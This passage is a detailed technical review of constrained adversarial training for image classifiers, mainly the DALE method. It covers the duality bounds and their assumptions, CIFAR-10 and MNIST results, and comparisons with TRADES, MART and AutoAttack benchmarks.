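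Chamon and colleagues repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10, where an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached 85.4% accuracy on clean images and less than 15% under PGD with $\varepsilon=0.01$, about a third of the usual attack size for that dataset. Constrained training produced a considerably more robust network, with better clean accuracy than adversarial training, but it could take 2 to 5 times as many epochs, depending on how strict the limit was. They chose the loss limits of 0.1 and 0.4 by trial and error to reach particular accuracies under attack, so the limit still needed tuning.

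In the run with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a limit of 0.1, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. Chamon and colleagues interpret this as the constraint first steering the network to a favourable region and then becoming almost unnecessary. This path would be impossible if the network were trained exactly at each multiplier, because the dual function is concave and the violation therefore could not increase as the multiplier grew. A positive violation at a multiplier near 200 would mean the optimal multiplier was about 200 or more, while slack at 0.5 would mean it was 0.5 or less. The multiplier was therefore responding to a network that was still learning, and its final value does not reliably measure how much the constraint raises the clean loss.

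The reported settings don't explain the multiplier's rise to 200 either. Chamon and colleagues describe updating the multiplier once per epoch with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, at a step size of at most 0.001. At that step size, Adam with its standard settings can change the multiplier by at most about 0.003 per update, so reaching 200 would take more than 60,000 epochs. The actual step size or update frequency must have been different.

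A further test started ordinary training, on clean images alone, from the constrained network. The result was less robust than the constrained network but more robust than a network trained the same way from random weights. Both runs minimised the same clean loss, which is the weighted sum with a multiplier of zero. The network that the procedure returns therefore depends on the path of training as well as on the final multiplier, and none of the convergence theorems describes that path.

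## What the theory guarantees for adversarial training itself

The general duality theorem doesn't cover the robust loss, so Robey and colleagues adapt its proof in their Proposition 4.4. The problem is still to minimise $\operatorname{Rob}(\theta)$ subject to $\operatorname{Clean}(\theta)\le\rho$. Its optimal value is $P^\star$, and $\hat D^\star$ is again the value of the empirical dual problem.

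### The bound and a missing term

Let $\zeta$ be the larger of the sampling errors of the robust loss and the clean loss. According to the proposition, with probability at least $1-5p$,

$$\big|P^\star-\hat D^\star\big|\le M\alpha+(1+\bar\nu)\,\zeta,$$

where $\bar\nu$ is the larger of two optimal multipliers, one for the sample and one for the true distribution. In addition, some minimiser of the sample Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier has a clean loss of at most $\rho+\zeta$.

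The proposition also limits the multiplier. If some classifier fits the data perfectly, its clean loss is zero and its slack is $\rho$. The argument behind the earlier bound $B/\xi$, with this classifier's robust loss in place of $B$, then gives

$$\nu^\star\le\frac{\operatorname{Rob}(\text{perfectly fitting classifier})}{\rho}.$$

With a robust loss of 4 and a limit of 0.8, the multiplier is at most $4/0.8=5$. For $M=1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\zeta=0.02$, the bound on the gap is then $0.01+6\times0.02=0.13$.

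A cross-entropy loss of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 1.8% for the true label. An ordinary network may do far worse under attack: if it gives the true label a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8 and the multiplier bound rises to 17. Any classifier whose clean loss is below $\rho$ also gives a bound, even if it doesn't fit the data perfectly, with its slack ($\rho$ minus its clean loss) in place of $\rho$. For example, a classifier with a robust loss of 1.5 and a clean loss of 0.5 again gives $1.5/0.3=5$.

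The term $M\alpha$ in the published bound is too small. The proof compares the original problem with a problem over averages of networks, where the constraint limit is tightened from $\rho$ to $\rho-M\alpha$. This adds $\nu M\alpha$ to the Lagrangian, but the proof drops the term. Chamon and colleagues keep it in their version.

A class of two classifiers shows that the term matters. Let the loss be the probability given to the wrong label, so $M=1$. Classifier F has a clean loss of 0 and a robust loss of 0.7, while G has 0.15 and 0.5. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.2, and the same perturbation is the worst for both. Every average of F and G then lies within $\alpha=0.1$ of one of them. With a limit of 0.14 only F is feasible, so $P^\star=0.7$. The dual value is the height at 0.14 of the straight line between the two classifiers, about 0.513. The gap is 0.187, but on a large enough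 sample the published bound allows only slightly more than 0.1. The corrected bound is

$$\big|P^\star-\hat D^\star\big|\le(1+\tilde\nu)M\alpha+(1+\bar\nu)\,\zeta,$$

where $\tilde\nu$ is the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem. Here $\tilde\nu=4/3$, which allows a gap of 0.233. In the earlier calculation, with both multipliers at 5, the correction raises the bound from 0.13 to 0.18.

### What the proposition asks of the loss and the network

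The loss must lie between 0 and $B$ and have a finite Lipschitz constant $M$. Cross-entropy, which is $-\log q$ when the model assigns probability $q$ to the true label, meets neither condition because both the loss and the magnitude of its slope, $1/q$, grow without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Capping the loss makes it bounded but non-convex, and the proposition requires convexity.

One remedy is to mix a small amount of the uniform distribution into the network's predicted probabilities. With ten classes, replacing each probability $q$ by $0.99q+0.001$ keeps the loss convex and gives $B\approx6.9$, but $M$ is 990, so $\alpha$ must be about 0.0001 to keep $M\alpha$ below 0.1. Another remedy is to treat the network's pre-softmax scores as its output. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores and changes at most twice as fast as the score that changes most, so $M=2$. The scores then need a bound,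 and $\alpha$ measures errors in scores instead of probabilities. Standard training neither mixes in the uniform distribution nor bounds the scores.

On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues also train with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and attacked outputs as the robust objective. The proposition doesn't cover this divergence, which compares two outputs rather than an output and a label. The convexity argument still works, because the divergence is jointly convex in the two distributions.

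The class of networks must be rich enough that, for any weighted average of two networks' outputs, some network in the class comes within $\alpha$ of that average at every input. The general theory requires closeness only on average over the data, which isn't enough here because an attacker could move an input to a place where the network is far from the average. A network of twice the size can compute the average by running the two networks side by side, but a class of fixed size might not contain anything close to it. Robey and colleagues give no estimate of $\alpha$.

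Their proof also requires a stronger assumption. It applies this one to the best function in the convex hull, which may be an average of many networks, but the assumption covers only two networks at a time. One can combine the networks in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but each round may add another $\alpha$ to the error, which could reach $3\alpha$ for eight networks. Assuming that every function in the hull is close to some network, as Chamon and colleagues do, repairs the proof.

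Strict feasibility is the easiest assumption to check. It requires some network to have a clean loss below $\rho-M\alpha$. Ordinary training usually produces a network with a low clean loss, and held-out data can confirm that the loss is low. If that loss is 0.2 and the limit $\rho$ is 0.8, the assumption holds as long as $M\alpha$ is below 0.6. With $M=990$, even an $\alpha$ of 0.001 would be too large, because $M\alpha$ would be 0.99.

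### Learning the robust loss from a sample

The remaining assumption is uniform convergence of both the clean and robust losses. For networks of a fixed size, this follows from a standard argument if the weights are bounded and the loss varies smoothly with them. If a small change in the weights changes the loss by at most $t$ at every input, perturbed or not, it also changes the largest loss over perturbations by at most $t$. A finite set of networks can therefore approximate the whole class, and the law of large numbers applies to each network in the set, so $\zeta$ goes to zero as the sample grows.

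This argument gives an error that grows roughly as the square root of the ratio of weights to training examples. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this square root is about 15, so the bound is uninformative for a loss that can't exceed 7. Robey and colleagues write that a growing body of evidence suggests uniform convergence for deep networks, which is plausible but doesn't provide a useful value of $\zeta$.

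Rademacher complexity is a finer measure because it usually depends on the size of the weights instead of their number. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) proved matching upper and lower bounds on it for binary classification under attack. They also proved a lower bound on it for neural networks under attack. The complexity is never smaller with an attack than without one.

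The linear case shows where the extra complexity comes from. If a classifier scores an input by $w\cdot x$, an attacker who can move each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ lowers the score of the correct label by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The class can now also vary this penalty to match random signs. If the weights have Euclidean length at most $W$, this adds at most

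$$\frac{W\varepsilon\sqrt n}{2\sqrt N}$$

to the complexity, for $n$ coordinates and $N$ examples. The usual bound without an attack is $W$ times the typical length of an input, divided by $\sqrt N$. If typical colour values are about half the maximum, that length is about $0.5\sqrt n$, and the addition is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the usual bound. At the usual CIFAR-10 attack size this is about 3%. Networks can amplify small changes from layer to layer, so the figure doesn't carry over to them.

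Yin and colleagues point out that their lower bound is on Rademacher complexity, not on the error of a trained classifier. Rademacher complexity determines how fast uniform convergence happens, but a learner might succeed without uniform convergence. This distinction matters under adversarial attack, because Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in *VC classes are adversarially robustly learnable, but only improperly* (2019) that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, although for some classes the learner has to return a predictor from outside the class.

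An example with $2m$ inputs, far apart and all labeled "cat", shows how this can happen. For every choice of $m$ of them, the class contains one classifier that labels every point "cat" except $m$ points, one within the attacker's reach of each chosen input. No two classifiers share any of these exceptions, so the class can't label any two points in all four possible ways, and its VC dimension is 1. Under attack, each classifier fails on exactly the $m$ inputs chosen for it.

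Suppose the data come evenly from only $m$ of the inputs, picked at random. The classifier built around the other $m$ is perfect. But a learner that has seen $m/2$ examples has no information about which of the remaining inputs occur in the data, so any classifier it picks from the class will fail, on average, on at least a third of the data. Since $m$ can be arbitrarily large, the VC dimension doesn't limit the number of examples such a learner needs. A predictor that always answers "cat" makes no errors, but it isn't in the class.

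Adversarial training returns a network from the class it searches, so it is a restricted learner. The assumption of uniform convergence excludes constructions with exceptions near arbitrarily many inputs, which smooth networks of bounded size can't have. The construction still shows that good behaviour on clean data alone does not guarantee a low robust loss.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the clean-loss limit comes "at little cost to the sample complexity". Whether this holds depends on the size of the multiplier $\bar\nu$, because the bound multiplies the sampling error by $1+\bar\nu$. With $\bar\nu=5$, offsetting this factor takes about 36 times as many examples.

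### Why the loss has to be convex

Proposition 4.4 requires the loss to be convex, although the general theorem of Chamon and colleagues allows non-convex losses. Robey and colleagues give no reason for this restriction and follow the 2020 proof, which assumed convexity.

If the loss is convex, the robust loss is convex in the predictor, as the clean loss is. When we average the outputs of two predictors, the loss at every perturbed input is at most the average of their two losses there, so the largest loss over all perturbations is at most the average of their two largest losses. The problem over averages of networks therefore has no duality gap, provided it has a strictly feasible point.

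The proof for the non-convex case instead combines two predictors, using one inside a region given by Lyapunov's theorem and the other outside it. This requires the loss at each input to depend only on the output at that input. Under attack, this condition fails near the region's boundary, because an attacker can push an input across the boundary to the predictor that does worse on it.

This shows that the proof fails, but its conclusion could still be true. The earlier example with answers $a$ and $b$ shows whether it is. Answer $a$ has a loss of 0 and a constraint risk of 1, and answer $b$ has a loss of 1 and a constraint risk of 0. The inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the average constraint risk on clean inputs must be at most 1/2. An attacker can now move each input by up to $\varepsilon\le1/2$ before the loss is computed.

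A feasible classifier must answer $b$ on at least half the interval. It does best by placing that half at one end, which creates only one seam. Inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the seam on the $a$ side also end up with answer $b$, so the robust loss is $1/2+\varepsilon$. At $\nu=1$ the Lagrangian is $1/2$ for both constant classifiers and $1/2+\varepsilon$ for the splice, and no other multiplier gives a better lower bound. The dual value is therefore $1/2$ and the gap is $\varepsilon$. The general theorem's conclusion thus fails for the robust loss, even though the data have no atoms and the class contains every splice.

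The gap in this example is small when the attack is small. More generally, splicing raises the robust loss by at most $B$ times the share of inputs that an attack can move across a seam. But Lyapunov's theorem doesn't control where the seams lie, and in many dimensions their position matters a great deal. For example, if CIFAR-10 classifiers are spliced at a threshold of overall brightness, an attacker can change the brightness by at most 8 out of 255, so only images close to the threshold can be moved across it.

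Suppose instead that the threshold applies to the sum of all 3,072 colour values, each given a random plus or minus sign. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can shift this sum by $3072\times0.031\approx96$. If each value has a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum typically varies by only about 14, so the attacker can move nearly every image to the threshold. Neither theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee when the robust objective is capped cross-entropy, which is bounded but not convex.

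The non-convex theorem covers attacks drawn from a fixed distribution. Attacked images prepared in advance, for example by running PGD on another network, form a second data distribution. The loss at each attacked image depends only on the network's output there, so splicing works as long as this distribution has no atoms. Chamon and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds for that distribution whether or not its images are adversarial for the trained model. They exclude worst-case attacks, which depend on the model. Replacing the worst perturbation with the optimal density $\lambda^\star$ doesn't remove this dependence, because $\lambda^\star$ depends on the network's outputs throughout the perturbation set.

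### From the bound to a trained classifier

Proposition 4.4 uses the exact maximum over perturbations, which no attack or sampler is guaranteed to find. If the search used in training reaches an average loss within $s$ of the maximum for every network, the dual value falls by at most $s$ and the bound on the gap grows by $s$. The guarantee on the clean loss doesn't change. Nobody knows $s$ for a real network, so the increase in the bound on the gap is also unknown.

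The proposition also assumes exact minimisation over the weights. For neural networks, Robey and colleagues rely on evidence that gradient descent trains large networks well, as the earlier papers do. They also suggest updating the weights faster than the multiplier.

Even exact training wouldn't guarantee a good classifier. The proposition says that one minimiser nearly meets the limit, and finding it is the problem of primal recovery. That minimiser's robust loss may also be well above $P^\star$, because the gap bound concerns only the dual value. On the sample, for a minimiser $\theta$ at the optimal multiplier $\hat\nu$,

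$$\widehat{\operatorname{Rob}}(\theta)=\hat D^\star+\hat\nu\,\big(\rho-\widehat{\operatorname{Clean}}(\theta)\big).$$

If $\hat\nu=5$ and the clean loss is 0.1 below the limit, the robust loss is 0.5 above the dual value.

A small gap also does not mean that the classifier is robust in absolute terms, since $P^\star$ is only the best value available in the class under the limit. If $P^\star$ is 1.5 in cross-entropy, a classifier that attains it typically gives the true label a probability of about 22% under attack. These guarantees cover only perturbations in $\Delta$, so a network trained against changes of up to 8 in each colour value has no guarantee against changes of 10 or a small rotation of the image.

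## The DALE algorithm and what its experiments show

Semi-Infinite Dual Adversarial Learning (DALE) combines the noisy search for perturbations with a multiplier that adapts during training. DALE changes the weights only slightly between multiplier updates, so the convergence theorems don't cover it, and the evidence for it is mostly experimental.

### One round of training

The multiplier starts at $\nu=0$. DALE takes a batch of $m$ images and searches for a perturbation $\delta_i$ of each with $L$ steps of the signed Langevin rule. (The listing in Robey's dissertation includes the sign function that the 2021 listing lacks.) DALE then takes one gradient step on the weights, with step size $\eta_p$:

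$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta_p}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla_\theta\Big[\ell_{\text{ro}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+\nu\,\ell_{\text{nom}}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\Big].$$

Finally, DALE updates the multiplier $\nu$ by the primal-dual rule, with step size $\eta_d$. With $\eta_d=0.001$, the value used for CIFAR-10, a clean loss of 1.5 and a limit of 0.8 would raise $\nu$ by $0.001\times(1.5-0.8)=0.0007$.

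The search, the robust term and the clean term can each use a different loss. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and attacked outputs for the search and the robust term, and cross-entropy for the clean term. The divergence doesn't depend on the true label, and it is zero for a network that returns the same output for every image. The labels enter only through the clean loss, which counts only when the multiplier $\nu$ is positive. At $\nu=0$, the objective therefore doesn't reward the network for distinguishing between classes.

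The divergence also causes a problem at the start of the search, because the dissertation's listing initializes every $\delta_i$ to zero, where the divergence is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm makes it defined, but the gradient there is still zero, so the noise alone would determine the signs of the first step. DALE with $L=1$ takes only that step, so it would be training on random noise. But it reached 39.0% accuracy under attack, far more than one would expect from training on noise, so the experiments probably started from a small random perturbation, as TRADES does.

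### How often the multiplier moves

The 2021 algorithm listing updates the multiplier after a full pass through the batches, using the clean loss averaged over the whole training set. But the reported behaviour is much more consistent with an update after every batch.

Robey describes a run with $\rho=0.7$ in which the clean loss starts above the limit, the multiplier $\nu$ grows, and the clean loss meets the limit after several epochs. A network with constant outputs has a clean loss of $\log 10\approx2.3$, which exceeds that limit by 1.6. With one update per epoch, $\nu$ would rise by at most about 0.0016 per epoch, so it would need about 60 epochs to reach 0.1. Until then, the divergence would dominate and keep the outputs close to constant.

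The reported figures are consistent with updating the multiplier once per batch. Times of 1.097 seconds per batch and 421 seconds per epoch imply about 385 batches in an epoch, each of about 130 images. An excess of 0.7 would then raise the multiplier by 0.27 in one epoch. These updates would have to use the clean loss on the current batch, because evaluating all 50,000 images 385 times per epoch would take far longer than the seven minutes an epoch took.

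More frequent multiplier updates also enforce the limit on the clean loss more tightly. The multiplier accumulates violations, so its final value bounds the average amount by which the clean loss exceeds the limit during training. Updating once per batch for 200 epochs gives 77,000 updates. With a step size of 0.001, a final multiplier of 0.1 then means an average excess of at most $0.1/(0.001\times77{,}000)\approx0.0013$. With 200 updates, the same multiplier would allow an average excess of up to 0.5.

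The final classifier can exceed the limit even when the average excess is small. Robey reports the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD on held-out images, regardless of its clean loss. The results tables list accuracies but not clean losses, so they don't show which reported networks meet their limits on new data.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments use a ResNet-18 and the usual attack limit of 8/255 per colour value. Robey and colleagues trained DALE for 200 epochs by stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01 that fell tenfold at epochs 150, 175 and 190. They chose this long schedule so the multiplier could settle before the learning rate first fell. The baselines performed almost equally well with the more usual 120 epochs.

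The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images, under the one-step attack FGSM, and under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20). PGD training uses ten steps of size 2/255 per image. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified examples. TRADES uses its usual weight $\beta=6$.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 28 |
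| FGSM | 72.6 | 49.7 | 40.7 | 53 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 55.2 | 49.6 | 422 |
| MART | 78.9 | 55.6 | 49.8 | 314 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 54.4 | 48.4 | 421 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 423 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 421 |

At $\rho=0.5$, DALE is as robust as PGD training and gets 2.2 points more of the clean images right. At $\rho=1.1$ it beats MART by 1.9 points under PGD-20 and by 3.2 points on clean images. (One version of the table labels this last row $\rho=1.0$, but the text and the fuller results give 1.1.)

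Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point, not counting variation between training runs. Robey and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports spreads of about 0.2 to 0.6 points over three runs for other robust networks at the same attack limit. DALE's lead over MART at $\rho=0.8$, 50.1 against 49.8, is well within such variation. The 1.9-point lead at $\rho=1.1$ is probably real for this attack.

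An epoch of DALE takes as long as an epoch of TRADES, since both compare the model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. A full run takes about 23 hours for DALE (200 epochs) and about 14 hours for TRADES (120 epochs).

### Changing the limit

A separate set of runs varies $\rho$ from 0.1 to 1.1, with ResNet-18 and with the deeper ResNet-50.

| Limit ρ | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD-20 | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD-20 |
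|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 1.5 | 93.8 | 16.7 |
| 0.2 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 93.7 | 16.3 |
| 0.3 | 88.7 | 31.2 | 90.1 | 24.8 |
| 0.4 | 86.4 | 44.3 | 86.2 | 38.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 | 86.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.6 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 52.0 |
| 0.7 | 85.3 | 50.3 | 84.7 | 51.4 |
| 0.8 | 83.8 | 50.1 | 84.3 | 50.8 |
| 0.9 | 83.8 | 51.3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| 1.0 | 82.2 | 51.2 | 82.1 | 50.1 |
| 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 49.9 |

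For ResNet-18, the limit controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 36.5. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.1 lowers clean accuracy by another 3.9 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 3.3. A limit near 0.5 or 0.7 is therefore a good choice for someone who can accept losing a few points of clean accuracy.

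The two tables give different clean accuracies for ResNet-18 at $\rho=0.8$, 85.0 and 83.8, but identical accuracies under both attacks. Two separate runs are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point on both, so a copying error is more likely. The 83.8 may have been copied from the row for $\rho=0.9$. The dissertation repeats both numbers.

This matters because the paper's headline result is a ResNet-18 with more than 85% clean accuracy and more than 50% accuracy under attack, which Robey and colleagues attribute to $\rho=0.8$. A clean accuracy of 85.0% at best equals the first threshold, and 83.8% is below it. The run with $\rho=0.7$ exceeds both thresholds, at 85.3% and 50.3%, so their results support the claim, but at a different limit and by only 0.3 points on each measure.

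ResNet-50 achieves the paper's best combination of clean accuracy (86.1%) and accuracy under attack (52.0%) at $\rho=0.6$. But accuracy under attack rises by 9.4 points between $\rho=0.5$ and $\rho=0.6$ while clean accuracy barely changes, and at $\rho=0.5$ the larger network is almost six points less robust than ResNet-18. This suggests that single runs vary a lot, or that training sometimes fails to find a good solution.

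Robey and colleagues write that raising the limit on clean loss lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy for both architectures, but for ResNet-50 both accuracies fall as the limit goes from 0.6 to 1.1. A looser limit can't make the best robust loss worse, but the robust loss here is the divergence, which a network can reduce by becoming less confident, without any gain in accuracy. A clean loss of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of about 33% for the true label (as a geometric average over images), even though the network labels about 82% of the images correctly. If the limit exceeded 2.3, a network with constant outputs would be optimal, with zero divergence and 10% accuracy. Both accuracies must therefore fall eventually, and for ResNet-50 the fall may already have begun at 0.6.

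### The number of search steps

Robey and colleagues also varied the number of steps $L$ used in training, for DALE with $\rho=1.0$ and for PGD with cross-entropy. They then tested every network against the same 20-step attack.

| Steps L | PGD training, clean | PGD training, PGD-20 | DALE, clean | DALE, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 36.6 | 85.4 | 47.1 |
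| 3 | 87.7 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 47.9 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 48.1 | 82.2 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 83.0 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 51.4 |

Three steps of DALE give a slightly more accurate and clearly more robust network than ten steps of PGD training. Going from three DALE steps to twenty raises accuracy under attack by only 1.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3 points, so stopping at three could save most of the search time. If DALE's step size is 2/255, as in the PGD baseline, a perturbation needs four steps to move from the centre of the allowed range to its edge, which would fit the early levelling-off in robustness.

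The table gives little support to the claim that DALE benefits from sampling. A sampler needs many steps before its samples follow the target distribution, whereas a method that only seeks to increase the loss can do well in a few. DALE also uses a different loss from PGD training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. TRADES with three steps would be a better comparison because it uses the same divergence as DALE.

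### MNIST

On MNIST, Robey and colleagues trained a four-layer network for 50 epochs, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. DALE, TRADES and PGD training performed similarly. With $\rho=1.0$, DALE reached 99.1% on clean digits, 97.7% under FGSM and 94.5% under ten steps of PGD. TRADES reached 98.9%, 96.5% and 94.0%, and PGD training reached 98.1%, 95.5% and 93.1%. With $\rho=0.5$, DALE reached 99.3% on clean digits, the same as ordinary training, and 94.0% under PGD, the same as TRADES.

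The clean-loss limit of 1.0 is very loose for a network that gets 99.1% of digits right. Robey and colleagues recommend 0.1 in their list of settings but report no result for it. They also don't show the multiplier for MNIST, so it isn't clear whether the constraint affected training.

A baseline network trained against FGSM classified 98.1% of digits correctly under FGSM, the best result of any method, but only 13.0% under ten steps of PGD. It had learned to withstand FGSM specifically, so testing it only with that weak attack would have overstated its robustness.

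### What produced the gain

DALE differs from the baselines by using the divergence instead of cross-entropy under attack, adding noise to the search for perturbations, and adapting the weight on the clean loss.

TRADES shares the first of these. Dividing its objective by $\beta$ doesn't change which network is best and gives

$$\mathrm{KL}+\tfrac1\beta\,\operatorname{Clean},$$

which is DALE's weighted sum with $\nu=1/\beta$. The usual weight $\beta=6$ corresponds to $\nu\approx0.17$. DALE with a fixed multiplier is therefore almost the same method as TRADES on paper, apart from a little noise.

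Robey and colleagues ran this version with ten fixed values of $\nu$ from 0.1 to 1.0. They observe that it is about as robust as TRADES and MART but less robust than the best adaptive runs. The best fixed run reached 49.5% accuracy under PGD-20, and the best adaptive run reached 51.7%. They conclude that DALE's strong robustness depends on adapting the multiplier.

In the same results, most of DALE's advantage over TRADES in clean accuracy appears even without adapting $\nu$. With $\nu$ fixed at 0.1, the network reached 86.4% on clean images and 49.5% under attack, and with $\nu$ fixed at 0.2, it reached 86.8% and 49.3%. Both fixed runs beat the adaptive runs at $\rho=0.5$ and $\rho=0.6$ on both measures. They also beat the TRADES baseline by about six points of clean accuracy at nearly the same robustness, even though the value of $\nu$ that corresponds to the TRADES weight lies between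 0.1 and 0.2.

Adaptation may account for the last two points of robustness, but a fixed weight of 0.05 might also have closed the gap, since accuracy under attack was still rising as $\nu$ fell towards 0.1, the smallest value tried. A more direct test would be to train a new network with the weight fixed from the start at the final multiplier from an adaptive run. If the new network did as well, adaptation would be useful for finding the weight but would not itself produce a better network.

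Comparing the fixed runs with the results that Zhang and colleagues published for TRADES in 2019 makes the puzzle sharper. Three of their weights correspond exactly to values of $\nu$ in the fixed runs:

| Multiplier ν | TRADES weight β | DALE with fixed ν, clean | DALE with fixed ν, attacked | Zhang and colleagues, clean | Zhang and colleagues, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 86.8 | 49.3 | 81.72 | 50.64 |
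| 0.5 | 2 | 86.5 | 46.8 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 84.5 | 45.8 | 87.01 | 44.68 |

Differences in the training and attack settings can explain small discrepancies, but they less easily explain the opposite trends in clean accuracy. Putting more weight on the clean loss made the network more accurate on clean images in Zhang and colleagues' runs, as expected, but made it both less accurate on clean images and less robust in the DALE runs. With exact training, a larger $\nu$ can't raise the clean loss on the training set, so either the networks overfitted or training fell short of the minimum.

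One possible cause is weight decay, a standard measure against overfitting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Robey and colleagues used the same weight decay, $w=0.0035$, for every method on CIFAR-10. Dividing an objective by $\beta$ leaves its minimiser alone but makes its gradient smaller relative to this shrinkage. If $G$ is the gradient of the TRADES objective, a step of DALE with $\nu=1/\beta$ is, leaving momentum aside,

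$$\theta-\eta_p\Big(\frac G\beta+w\theta\Big)=\theta-\frac{\eta_p}{\beta}\big(G+\beta w\,\theta\big).$$

This is a step of TRADES with a learning rate $\beta$ times smaller and a weight decay $\beta$ times larger. For $\beta=6$, the effective weight decay is 0.021. A smaller multiplier protects more strongly against overfitting, which would fit the better results at small $\nu$. It could also help explain the good results of the adaptive runs with loose limits, if their multipliers ended up small. Running TRADES with its whole objective divided by six would be enough to check this.

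Another candidate is how the divergence is averaged. Some software averages it over the ten classes as well as the images, which makes it ten times smaller and changes the weight that a given $\nu$ represents. Such details can easily matter more than whether the multiplier is fixed or adaptive.

The published ablations vary the limit, the multiplier and the number of steps, but none removes the noise. Noise at the level used on CIFAR-10 probably changes the search very little, so it is unlikely to have caused a six-point gain in clean accuracy.

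The comparison also favours DALE because it had more tuning. Its limit could be chosen from eleven values, while TRADES and MART each used a single weight taken from earlier work. In Zhang and colleagues' results, lowering the TRADES weight from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 2.4 points. DALE at $\rho=0.7$, with 85.3% clean accuracy and 50.3% under attack, is about two points more robust than the TRADES network with weight 2. That gain is worthwhile, but less striking than the comparison with a single TRADES network suggests.

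### A stronger test

Accuracy under PGD-20 is an upper limit on true robustness, since another attack may succeed where PGD fails. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, has become the usual way to tighten that limit. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can make a network look better by tuning the attack badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its parts:

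- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- Targeted Auto-PGD pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. Its loss is a ratio of differences between the network's scores, so multiplying all the scores by the same number has no effect on it. A very confident network can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, and this loss avoids the problem.
- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class.
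- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a wider network trained with a fast one-step method had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In the same study, a network trained against plain FGSM classified 84.89% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack.

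Robey and colleagues tested DALE only against FGSM and PGD. The chapter on DALE in Robey's dissertation uses the same attacks, although a later chapter on another method uses AutoAttack. How much accuracy drops from PGD-20 to AutoAttack varies with the training method, and DALE would lose its lead over MART if its accuracy dropped two points more than MART's. DALE's ranking under PGD-20 is therefore weak evidence about its ranking under AutoAttack.

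### DALE among current results

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, it uses the same limit of 8/255 as the DALE experiments. According to the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, its organisers exclude defences that only obstruct gradient-based attacks, and they add results from stronger attacks when someone supplies them.

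DALE's 2021 claim to a new state of the art can hold only among networks of similar size that use the standard training set. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the leaderboard, in which one network from 2019 had 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack, and one from 2020 had 88.25% and 60.04%. Both are well ahead of DALE on both measures, even though they were tested against a stronger attack, but they were also larger (WideResNet-28-10) and had extra training images.

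Extra data also made a large difference to small networks. The same copy lists a PreActResNet-18, which is similar to DALE's ResNet-18, trained with 100 million synthetic images. This result, presented in 2021 at the same conference as DALE, was 87.35% accuracy on clean images and 58.50% under attack. The network beat DALE at $\rho=1.1$ by 5.3 points on clean images and 6.8 under attack. The margin under attack is several times DALE's own lead over its baselines.

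Current networks are far ahead of both. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a short third-party list of RobustBench scores, lists a very large network (WRN-70-16) at 71.1% under AutoAttack. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%. As benchmark results, DALE's 82.1% and 51.7% are now of historical interest. A limit on the clean loss might still help a modern network, but testing this would require a comparison with a well-tuned fixed weight, using the same architecture and data.

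## The same method with other transformations and with constraints at every point

An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image is only one source of change. Someone may also rotate the image, crop it or darken it. Write $G(x,\delta)$ for the transformed image, where $\delta$ might be an angle between −135 and 135 degrees. The robust loss is then

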